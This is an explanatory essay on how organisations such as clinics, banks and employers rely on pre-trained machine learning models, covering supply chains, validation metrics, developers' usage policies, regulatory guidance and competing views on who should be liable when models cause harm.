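# Using pre-trained machine learning models in high-stakes settings: reliability and responsibility

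## What pre-trained models are and how organisations come to rely on them

A pre-trained model is a machine learning model that one organisation has trained and others reuse, with or without training it further. Hospitals use such models to read scans, banks to score loan applicants and employers to sort job applications. These are high-stakes settings, in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. The organisation relying on the model in these settings often had no part in building it and cannot examine its inner workings.

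### Training and reuse

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far each output falls from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. A hospital's own analysts can train a small model, such as one that predicts from vital signs which patients will get worse, but they can't train a large language model, which learns to produce text from enormous collections of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions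 of dollars.

Adapting a pre-trained model costs far less than training one from scratch. An organisation can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from its own field, such as radiology images, which changes the weights. Or it can prompt the model, leaving the weights unchanged and adding written instructions, perhaps with a few sample answers, before each input. Either way, it then needs ordinary software around the model, such as a screen to type into, a filter for harmful content and a link to a database.

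Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Supply Chains* that a single organisation, often a single researcher, used to build a model from end to end. The change began with shared datasets, followed by methods for adapting an existing model to a new task. After 2022, general-purpose models made it normal to start from someone else's work. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, examined 2,928 open-source projects that use machine learning and found that 1,209 (41%) load pre-trained models from public collections. Most of the projects they classified by hand were code libraries, so the figure is better evidence of how programmers work than of what hospitals or banks do.

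### Three ways to obtain a model

A hypothetical clinic wants help with triage, the decision about which patients to see first. Patients type their symptoms into a form on the clinic's website. A language model labels each message urgent or routine, and a nurse deals with the urgent ones first. The clinic cannot train a language model, so it must get one from somebody else.

The clinic could download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own machines. One example is Google's *MedGemma*, a collection of models for medical text and images. Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced an update to it in January 2026 in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. With a model like this, the clinic would hold the weights, though often not the data or code that produced them. It could fine-tune the model as it liked and keep patients' messages on its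 own computers. It would also keep running the version it had tested, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. But it would have to pay for hardware and skilled staff. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 in total, while some much smaller models ran on a personal computer. The developer also cannot recall a released model or make anyone install a correction.

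Calling a model through an API is less work. An API is an interface through which the clinic's software sends each message to a model on another organisation's servers and gets the answer back. The clinic sees only the inputs and outputs. The developer keeps the weights and can change them, sometimes without the clinic's knowledge. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but on the developer's terms. The patients' messages pass through the host's servers, and the host can monitor how customers use the model and block uses it forbids. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts this oversight as an advantage of API access, since downloaded copies are hard to track.

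The clinic's third option is to buy a finished triage product that contains a model. The vendor chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides when to change either. The clinic sees only a screen and a settings menu. Its patients' data goes to the vendor and, if the vendor calls another company's API, to that company too, even though the clinic may have no contract with it. Hopkins and colleagues note that participants in such a supply chain generally know their immediate suppliers but may not know their suppliers' suppliers. A clinic that buys products from two vendors might therefore not realise that both run on the same model and share its mistakes.

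### The parties between developer and patient

Three roles recur in every version of the story. The developer trains the model. The vendor builds it into a product and sells that product, and is sometimes the developer too. The deployer puts the model or product to use in decisions about people; here that is the clinic. (Usage varies: some authors also apply "deployer" to the company that builds the product.)

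Suppose the clinic hires a small software company to build its tool, and the company calls a large developer's model through an API. The patient's message goes from the website to the software company's program, which adds its instructions and sends everything to a cloud provider's data centre, where the developer's model runs. The answer comes back the same way to the clinic's screen, and the nurse acts on it. The cloud provider, the software company, the clinic and the nurse are therefore all between the developer and the patient. The tool also depends on chip makers, the firms whose workers labelled training examples, and any hospital whose records were used in fine-tuning. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call a party "upstream" of those it supplies and "downstream" of those that supply it. They started from 36 model providers, searched public documents,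 and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Their data do not include private deals.

Such chains also occur outside medicine. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that relies on a model for predicting the quality of candidates. That model relies on a tool for extracting text, which relies on software that recognises printed characters. If the software misreads a CV, an employer who rejects the applicant as a result is three steps away from the error.

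The developer, the company that builds the application and the user all shape how the model handles a message. *Position is Power* (2025) describes their instructions as layers, in which the developer's take precedence, then the company's, then the user's. The clinic's patient writes only the last layer and does not see the others. Knowledge about the model and its use is also divided. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while those who adapt the models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable. In the example, the developer may have measured how often its model misreads negation ("no chest pain since Tuesday") without knowing that a clinic sorts patients with it, while the clinic understands the harm of missing a heart attack but has never seen that measurement.

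### Software contracts, and why models lack them

Programmers build on other people's code all the time, mostly without testing it first. What makes this reasonable is the contract, a statement of which inputs a function accepts (the precondition) and what it will return for them (the postcondition). An essay in Machine Learning Times, *Machine Learning Models are Missing Contracts*, illustrates this with a function from the mathematics module of the programming language Python. The function finds approximate square roots. Its precondition is that the input *n* is a whole number with 2⁶² ≤ *n* < 2⁶⁴. Its postcondition is that the output *a* satisfies

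(*a* − 1)² < *n* < (*a* + 1)²

which means that *a* lies within 1 of the true root. If *n* is a perfect square, only the exact root qualifies; otherwise the whole numbers on either side of the root both do. A programmer who reads these two lines can use the function at once, with no need to test it or study how it works.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the general form. For a function *F*, the contract holds if, for every input *I*,

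pre(*I*) ⇒ post(*I*, *F*(*I*))

or in words: whenever the input meets the precondition, the input and output together meet the postcondition. The formula also settles blame. If someone passes the number 7 to the square-root function and gets nonsense, the fault is the caller's, because 7 is outside the permitted range. If 2⁶³ produces nonsense, the fault lies with whoever wrote the function.

Unlike the function, the triage model comes with neither half of a contract. It has no stated precondition: it accepts any text, whether a message in Portuguese, a list of drug names or a father's account of his baby's rash, and returns every answer in the same form, with no indication of which inputs produce useful answers. The natural precondition would be that new messages resemble the ones in the training data, but a clinic that cannot see those data cannot check this, and there is no agreed threshold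 for resemblance. *MLGuard* (2023) proposes contracts that a computer can check, including a condition that inputs follow a distribution similar to the training data's. Because such a check can be uncertain, the programmer must also specify what to do when it reports a violation with, say, 55% confidence. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* starts from a desired condition on a trained network's output and works backwards through the layers to a condition on the input; its evaluation covered 29 models. Both are research proposals, and a clinic cannot expect a language model it buys to come with either.

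It is even harder to write a postcondition for a model, which would state what must be true of its output. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that people turn to machine learning exactly when they have no specification to give a programmer. They contrast it with tax software, which has a bug that must be fixed if it gets even one valid return wrong. A model that gets one case in a hundred wrong may be doing as well as anyone expected, because nobody promised a correct answer in any particular case. On a hard enough problem, users might be happy with a model that is right 30% of the time.

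Several developers can offer a narrower guarantee, that a language model's output will fit a fixed format, so the clinic's program can count on receiving either "urgent" or "routine". But Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Specifications* that such guarantees typically cover an answer's syntax and not its meaning. Contracts also make sense for the code around a model. Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, drew 413 informal specifications from programmers' online questions about four machine learning libraries. The ones programmers most often needed concerned which values they may pass to a function and the order in which to call functions. A program that meets all of these requirements can still label a stroke patient "routine".

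Without contracts, it is also hard to tell which component failed. Kästner and colleagues discuss a captioning system made of three models, which described one photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model had detected a blender that was not there, though with low confidence. The second had turned the words into an odd sentence, and the third had picked that sentence from 500 candidates. None of the three had a specification to violate. In another photograph, correcting the first model's output made the final caption worse. If an engineer with full access to all three models cannot tell which is to blame, it will be harder for a clinic, a software company and a developer who each see only their own part.

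Developers often say openly how little they promise. Google lists triage among the possible uses of MedGemma but states that the model "requires validation" for the intended use. Google DeepMind adds in *High-dimensional medical imaging* that the outputs are "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment, and that all need independent verification.

### How to measure what nobody has promised

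Validation means running a model on cases with known answers that it did not see in training, and counting how often it is right. The result depends heavily on where the cases come from. External validation uses cases from people or places that played no part in building the model. Local validation uses the deployer's own cases, before and during use. For example, the software company would be doing external validation if it tested the triage tool on messages from two clinics whose data it never used in development. The example clinic would be doing local validation if it tested the tool on its own last thousand messages.

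Suppose the clinic does so, and a doctor who has not seen the tool's answers reads all thousand messages and decides which were urgent. The counts might be these:

| | Doctor: urgent | Doctor: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: urgent | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool: routine | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of routine cases that it correctly does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The nurse notices this last number most, because more than half the messages at the top of the list are not urgent. The patients who may come to harm are the 20 in the lower left cell, whose urgent cases the tool missed.

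Positive predictive value depends on how common urgent cases are. At a second clinic, where only 20 messages in 1,000 are urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so the positive predictive value would drop from 47% to 14%. A vendor could quote the 47% figure to the second clinic without meaning to mislead it.

Many models return a score instead of a label, and the deployer chooses how high a score must be to trigger an alert. Researchers often report the AUROC for these models, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two urgent patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two routine patients score 0.7 and 0.2, the model ranks three of the four urgent-routine pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking,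 it would stay at 0.75 if all four scores were halved, but a clinic with an alert threshold of 0.5 would then miss both urgent patients.

### Two questions and three views

An organisation that relies on a pre-trained model would like a contract that guarantees how the model will behave, but it has only measurements of the model's performance, often made by somebody else. This leaves open how to show that the model works where people use it, and who should answer for the harm when it fails.

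One view is that the deployer should test the model on its own cases and take responsibility for the results. A second is that each party in the supply chain should be responsible for what it could know and change. A third is that high-stakes decisions need models built and certified for the purpose, rather than general-purpose models adapted later.

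## The view that the deploying organisation should test the model and answer for it

People who would give this duty to the deployer argue first that the deployer knows things the developer doesn't. The clinic in the earlier example knows who its patients are, how they word their messages and what the nurse does with an alert. It can also judge how bad each kind of mistake is. In the earlier test, the triage tool missed 20 urgent cases in 1,000 messages and raised 90 false alerts. Suppose a lower alert threshold would cut the misses to 10 but raise the false alerts to 240. The change would add 150 false alerts to avoid 10 misses, so it is worth making only if a missed urgent case is more than 15 times as bad as a false alert. A clinic hours from the nearest hospital might put that ratio at 100, while one whose patients can phone a nurse at any hour might put it at 10. The developer can report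 the model's error rates at each threshold but can't choose one threshold that suits both clinics.

The deployer also chose what to use the model for. A general-purpose model goes to law firms, game studios and hospitals, and its developer cannot test it for every job that customers will give it. OpenAI used to review customers' applications individually. According to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), customers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, and the company stopped asking them to register their applications in November 2022. OpenAI now monitors for violations instead, though it still reviews some uses in advance, including law enforcement.

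Health lawyer Alaap Shah takes a similar position on legal grounds. In an interview for PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), he pointed out that laws passed without AI in mind still apply to it. A hospital whose chatbot gives different advice to different demographic groups could therefore face a discrimination claim, even if another company built the chatbot.

### Recurring local validation

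Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) turn this view into a procedure for medicine in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Researchers are supposed to follow external validation, which tests a model on outside data, with studies of whether the model helps in practice. They rarely do, so people end up judging a model's safety by the external test. Yet researchers often choose the outside data because it is available, not because it resembles data from the hospitals that will use the model.

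Many medical models also rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts which discharged patients will be readmitted could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given the differences in patients, treatment and record-keeping. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, likewise argue that good results in one external test are not enough, because patients and methods of measurement vary between places and change over time.

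Under the proposal, a hospital first runs the model on its own past records. It then runs the model on current patients in "silent mode", in which the software records each output without showing it to staff. Analysts later compare these outputs with the correct answers. The hospital fine-tunes the model on the data from this phase, puts it into use, and repeats the tests at intervals. A hospital without suitable records can begin with silent mode. Software companies already maintain their own models in much this way.

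The proposal is a two-page letter supported by arguments rather than a trial comparing hospitals with and without the procedure. Youssef and colleagues also expect local validation to capture how staff respond to a model, which can differ between hospitals that receive the same alerts. Staff see no alerts in silent mode, so the hospital would have to keep measuring after the tool goes live. A clinic that bought a finished product might be unable to fine-tune it but could still count its mistakes.

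Local testing also does not have to be the deployer's work. Youssef and colleagues mention the hospital software company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After criticism of the model's local performance, Epic announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. Youssef and colleagues count this as support for local validation, but the developer would do the tuning.

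### What developers' usage policies require

Developers assign much of the responsibility to customers through usage policies, which set out what customers may use a model for and with what safeguards. OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on November 20, 2026, forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including in medicine, law, employment, credit, insurance and housing. It also bars customers from building tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

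Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas, defines 11 high-risk areas, which cover setting triage priority, approving loans and ranking job candidates. In each area, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. That person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided". The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. In 2025 such requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, but they now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's models for these recommendations. Some decisions wholly in a person's favour are exempt. Where the law allows, an insurer may pay a claim without human review, but a bank may not approve a loan that way.

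Google's rules are stricter for medicine. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits customers from using the service "in clinical practice, to provide medical advice" or in any way that requires approval from a medical device regulator. The example clinic therefore could not build its triage tool on this API. In other fields, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision".

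If the clinic instead downloaded MedGemma, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) would make it "solely responsible" for the outputs and for deciding whether the model suits its purpose. The terms also prohibit any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device.

Of these policies, only the one from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, explicitly requires testing. Customers who use its AI services for consequential decisions, such as diagnosis, hiring or lending, must assess the risks and put in place "appropriate human oversight, testing, and other use case-specific safeguards". They and their users are "responsible for all decisions made". The other policies hold the customer responsible but don't require it to measure anything. A clinic could comply with OpenAI's clause by having a nurse check every label, without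 ever counting how many urgent messages the tool had labelled routine.

Developers benefit from these rules, so their support for the view is weaker evidence that it is right. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents such disclaimers as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims.

The policies also seem to have limited effect on what people build. Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, read the code of 173 open-source projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. A model's output drove decisions in 45 of them, and 36 of those had no human step. They judged that 25 of the 45 potentially broke the terms of a model they used. One driving project, for instance, passed a model's output straight to the throttle and brakes. The count could be too high or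 too low. It includes projects that only make recommendations, and code cannot show whether a person reviews the results afterwards. Open-source projects may also differ from the products that hospitals and banks buy.

### Banks and the models they buy

US bank supervisors have dealt with bought models for longer than AI developers have had usage policies. Their main guidance from 2011 was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced on April 17, 2026, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Like the advocates of local validation, the regulators say a model's risk depends on how it is used. They say that similar models can pose different risks at two banks, and that even an accurate model is risky if a bank misapplies it.

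Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model. Good practice under the guidance would run roughly as follows:

1. The bank adds the model to its inventory and decides how much scrutiny it needs. A complex model with many assumptions, used for a large share of the bank's lending, needs more than a simple one used for a minor task.
2. Before first use, people with enough expertise and independence to challenge the model examine its design, assumptions and data. Where theory is of little help, they can compare it with other models.
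3. They compare its predictions with real outcomes. If the model gave a group of past borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 5% should have defaulted.
4. Once the model is in use, the bank keeps checking it as customers, products and markets change. If performance slips too far, the bank adjusts, recalibrates or rebuilds the model.

The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methods behind its product, but they say the principles of model risk management "remain applicable". The bank, or an outside firm it hires, should validate the product, learn about its design and development data, and monitor its results. If the vendor customises the model for the bank, the bank should also document and evaluate the changes.

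This guidance is not binding. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It would normally cover the bank's credit-scoring model, but the bank would have to work out its own controls for a language model that summarises loan applications. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described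 that request as planned.

### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Medical device makers have long used other people's software in their products, such as the operating system in an infusion pump. The international standard for device software, IEC 62304, calls such components "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate records of how it was developed. A general-purpose language model in a triage product fits the first description.

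The manufacturer of the device takes responsibility for these components. It identifies each component and its version, and specifies what the device needs the component to do. It then works out how a failure could hurt someone, following ISO 14971, a separate risk management standard that Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* calls a prerequisite. It also looks through the component's known faults and tests the component as part of the device.

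The amount of work depends on the harm the software could do. According to MedDeviceGuide, a guide for manufacturers, software that cannot injure anyone is Class A and needs little documentation. Software that could cause non-serious injury is Class B, and software that could cause death or serious injury is Class C.

The duty continues after the device is on sale. The manufacturer must watch for new faults and security weaknesses in the component. When the component changes, even if someone else changed it, the manufacturer must assess the effect on the device and verify that the new version still meets its requirements. If the manufacturer finds new risks, it updates its risk documents. The contents list of the standard, last amended in 2015, also includes analysing reported problems for trends (IEC, 2015).

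In this way the manufacturer supplies part of the contract that pre-trained models lack. The maker of a triage product can set its own requirement, for example that the product flag at least 95% of urgent messages, and test each version against it. This works less well for a model behind an API, because the model may change without the manufacturer knowing that it needs retesting.

However, device practice supports only part of this view. Its principle is that whoever builds a component into a product for patients should answer for that component. The manufacturer is usually the vendor, and a hospital that buys a finished device does not have to repeat the manufacturer's work. The principle applies to a clinic only if the clinic builds its own tool, for instance from an open-weight model.

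The standard is also old. Its first edition predates the iPhone, and the Johner Institute, which follows its revision, reported in July 2026 that the second may not appear until 2029. The committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft.

### Answering for what the deployer cannot see or change

The main objection is that this view makes the deployer answer for things it can't know or control. Suppose the clinic's tool often misses heart attacks in messages that mix English and Portuguese. The cause may be training data the clinic has never seen, and the clinic can't correct the fault even after finding it. If 500 clinics buy the same tool, each must find the fault separately, although one correction by the developer might fix it for all. The bank guidance has the same problem, since it calls for banks to understand how a vendor developed its model but accepts that the vendor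 may not tell them.

Defenders can reply that the clinic doesn't need to know the cause. It can count the missed heart attacks, decline to buy the tool and let the nurse read messages in the order they arrive. It can also make the purchase conditional on test results for patients like its own, notice before the model changes, and the right to keep using the version it tested. Vendors would then have a reason to get this information from developers. If the clinic buys the tool without it, the clinic is choosing to take a risk that its patients haven't agreed to.

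The strength of this reply depends on the buyer. Large customers can sometimes negotiate. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain governments. But these arrangements concern permitted uses, not access to information about the model. Smaller customers generally have to accept standard terms. One AWS policy, for example, requires customers to describe their intended uses on request but does not require AWS to disclose how a model was trained or tested.

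Even a clinic that downloads MedGemma and tests a fixed copy does not fully control it. Google may end the agreement if it decides that a regulator is likely to treat Google as the manufacturer, and the clinic must then delete the model. A clinic can still refuse to buy a model, but this is easier with a new product than with a model that arrives in an update to records software the clinic already uses. Refusing also protects patients only if the clinic has staff who can find the model's faults before the clinic signs a contract.

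## The view that responsibility should follow control along the supply chain

A second view divides responsibility so that each organisation in the supply chain answers for what it could have known and changed. With a clinic's triage tool, the developer would answer for a model that misreads "no chest pain since Tuesday", the vendor for badly written instructions, and the clinic for leaving alerts unread overnight. If the clinic answered for everything the tool did, it would sometimes be held responsible for a mistake that only the developer could have found. Dividing responsibility is hard in practice because, after a patient is harmed, someone has to work out whose part of the system went wrong.

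### Many hands

This difficulty is older than modern machine learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault in what they did. She thought computers tended to hide both the cause and the fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning.

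Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. "Many hands" is the problem that so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose contribution caused the harm. "Bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which no one is at fault. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth barrier is "ownership without liability", in which software companies own and sell their products but disclaim responsibility for them in the terms of service.

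Machine learning makes the problem of many hands worse. Suppose the triage tool labels a heart attack as routine. One team at the developer chose the training data, and another picked the best of several trained versions. The software company wrote the instructions, and the clinic set the alert threshold. Any of these choices, or two of them together, could have caused the error. Cooper and colleagues point out that the pre-trained models programmers build on are themselves the product of many hands. They think at least part of the blame could lie with the developer if it never made clear what such a model was suitable for.

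Machine learning has also made it easier for developers to excuse failures as "bugs". Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that tests suggest will be right 94% of the time. When it misses a patient's cancer, its developers can truthfully say that they expected some errors. If its accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug too, even if the cause was carelessness. But what counts as unavoidable can change as tools for finding errors improve. Some bugs that programmers once excused are now treated as evidence of negligence.

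Cooper and colleagues believe that tracing harms through pre-trained parts is "an addressable technical challenge". The captioning system described earlier is a reason for caution, since even engineers who could inspect all three of its models struggled to say which was at fault. Companies in a supply chain can usually see much less. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of how far a company can see along its chain.

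Developers also may not try to look that far. Drawing on work by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) write in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that developers who build one module of a system feel that everything outside it is beyond their control. Sometimes they are right, as the developer of a language model can't make a nurse read her alerts. But the developer can ask customers what they use the model for, and tell them about mistakes it has already measured.

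### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another argument for dividing responsibility is economic and doesn't depend on who deserves blame. If the law makes an organisation pay for a kind of harm, that organisation has a reason to prevent it. The law should therefore place the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider".

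Suppose 100 clinics use the same triage model, and it often misses heart attacks in messages that mix English and Portuguese. The developer could correct this for $200,000 by collecting suitable examples and training the model further. Or each clinic could spend $10,000 on software that detects such messages and sends them straight to a nurse. If nobody acts, each clinic's patients will suffer harm valued at $30,000.

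Now suppose instead that one clinic's website cuts off messages after 500 characters, so the model doesn't receive symptoms that patients mention after that point. The clinic could correct its form for $2,000. The developer would first have to find the problem by inspecting the software at all 100 clinics, at $1,000 each.

| Fault | Cost if the developer acts | Cost if clinics act |
|---|---|---|
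| Model misreads mixed-language messages at 100 clinics | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One clinic's form cuts off long messages | At least $100,000 | $2,000 |

The developer should pay for the first fault and the clinic for the second. The number of users also matters, because with the figures in the first row, correcting the model centrally is cheaper only if more than 20 clinics use it.

If the mixed-language fault did less damage, say $5,000 per clinic, making the clinics liable would not get it fixed. It would make no sense for a clinic to spend $10,000 to prevent a $5,000 loss. Yet the harm across all 100 clinics would total $500,000, and the developer could have prevented it for $200,000.

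In principle, the clinics could avoid this by each paying the developer $2,000 to correct the model. But they may not know of one another, and each would prefer the other 99 to pay. It is much simpler to make the developer liable and let it recover the cost through its prices.

Sometimes no single party is best placed to prevent a harm, and each party needs its own duty. The developer may know how often its model misreads negation, and the clinic could have a nurse read every message that mentions chest pain. But the clinic won't know it needs this precaution unless the developer publishes the error rate, and publishing it won't prevent harm unless clinics act on it.

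*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Chris Reed and five student researchers, reaches a similar position from a legal perspective. They would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. They explain that a bank or other regulated firm might not know about a risk in a system it uses because its suppliers keep the information confidential or don't have it, or because the risk appears only when several suppliers' technologies interact. Even so, they would keep the firm as "the primary responsible actor" and add duties for its suppliers. Microsoft, which supplies AI to such firms, funded the research.

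The economic argument depends on accurate cost estimates. A legislator has to estimate the costs in advance for whole classes of faults, while a court estimates them afterwards, when it knows which precaution would have worked. The costs also change. If a new tool let clinics test for language problems for $500 each, the clinics in the first example would become the party with the lower costs.

### The American Medical Association's framework

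The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, proposed a division of this kind for medicine in an issue brief published on October 29, 2026, and announced as *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that, in the AMA's view, physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy clinical AI have distinct responsibilities for keeping patients from harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to act as the safeguard between the AI and the patient when they don't control much of the AI's development and deployment.

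The AMA was more specific about liability two weeks later, when it adopted a policy that Bettelheim (2026) describes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The policy calls for federal and state laws under which:

- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
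- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the use of a particular product.

By implication, physicians would still be responsible for using a product in ways its maker did not intend. The AMA also gives the example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what information the system used. If the hospital also requires her to use it, she controls neither the choice of tool nor its inputs, and the AMA would direct the patient's claim to the manufacturer, the vendor and possibly the hospital.

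This view resembles the cheapest-preventer argument. According to Medical Economics, a speaker on an AMA panel said the association has long held that responsibility should fall on "the person or entity best situated". Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that in many cases this would be the developer, vendor, implementer or buyer of the technology, and often not the physician. Physicians would still bear some responsibility, however. A speaker on the same panel said that those who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

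*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the October framework also targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a court orders a vendor to pay $1 million for a faulty triage product, but the hospital has promised to indemnify the vendor, the hospital pays and the vendor loses its reason to prevent the next error. A law that placed liability on whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply would achieve little if standard contracts shifted it to another party.

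An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians' writing, objects to terms that put all the risk from a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It suggests that vendors make clear performance claims, define the intended use and offer "real indemnification", meaning they would cover the clinician's losses. Indemnities can therefore support or undermine this view of responsibility, depending on who gives them.

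The AMA represents physicians, and its proposals would reduce what physicians pay. Other groups' positions also serve their own interests. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how systems perform, Bettelheim writes, on the grounds that many are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These groups could all accept that responsibility should follow control and still disagree about who has control. For example, a hospital that can't examine how a product works still decides whether its doctors must use it.

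### Hiring systems assembled from parts

It is particularly hard to say who controls an outcome when no single component produces it. Sharma and Molamohammadi study this problem in hiring, where an employer's system may combine one vendor's software for extracting information from CVs with another's for ranking candidates. They draw on published research, the EU's AI Act, and laws in Colorado and New York City, and took no new measurements of hiring systems.

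They argue that CV-reading software may show no bias when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination once it is connected to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. Discrimination can also arise more simply, when small differences multiply. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as a sign of adverse impact.

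Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. The CV software reads every CV from group A but fails to read 150 from group B, and those applicants drop out. Group B's success rate at this stage is 85% of group A's. The ranking software then selects 40% of the remaining candidates from group A and 36% of those from group B, a ratio of 90%. Both vendors can report that their products satisfy the four-fifths rule. But 400 people from group A reach an interview and only 306 from group B, so the ratio for the whole system is 76.5%, below the rule's 80% threshold.

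The employer could discover this by counting who reaches an interview, if it knew which group each applicant belonged to. But it would not know which vendor to ask for a correction, and each could say its own product had passed. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data needed for an audit but have no duty to share it. Vendors also update their components at different times, so the system an auditor tested in January may be different by June.

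New York City's law puts all the obligations on the employer, which must commission a bias audit each year and publish a summary. Vendors can cite trade secrets and decline to take part. According to research that Sharma and Molamohammadi cite, only 5% of employers posted the required reports, and a review of 116 audits found widespread under-reporting, for instance because demographic data were missing. These figures alone don't show how much of the failure was due to vendors, since some employers may have ignored the law.

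Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong. Cooperating vendors could run the same 2,000 CVs through the assembled system, replacing one component at a time to see which change closed the gap. This would be laborious, and might show that two components were jointly responsible. But the larger obstacle in their account is that vendors have little obligation to help.

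### Finding out who is in the chain

Asking a supplier to cooperate requires knowing that it is a supplier. Cen and colleagues published a map of the AI supply chain in November 2026, which they hope will help show where regulators could intervene most effectively. Their software ran Google searches for each month since November 2022 and collected over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. A language model then extracted the relationships mentioned in these documents, such as one company investing in another or supplying it with a model. Each relationship in the public dataset links to its source, so readers can check what the model extracted.

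Only 4,520 of the roughly 9,700 organisations on the map appear in at least three entries, so more than half are included based on just one or two. Coverage is densest around large model providers because the searches started from them.

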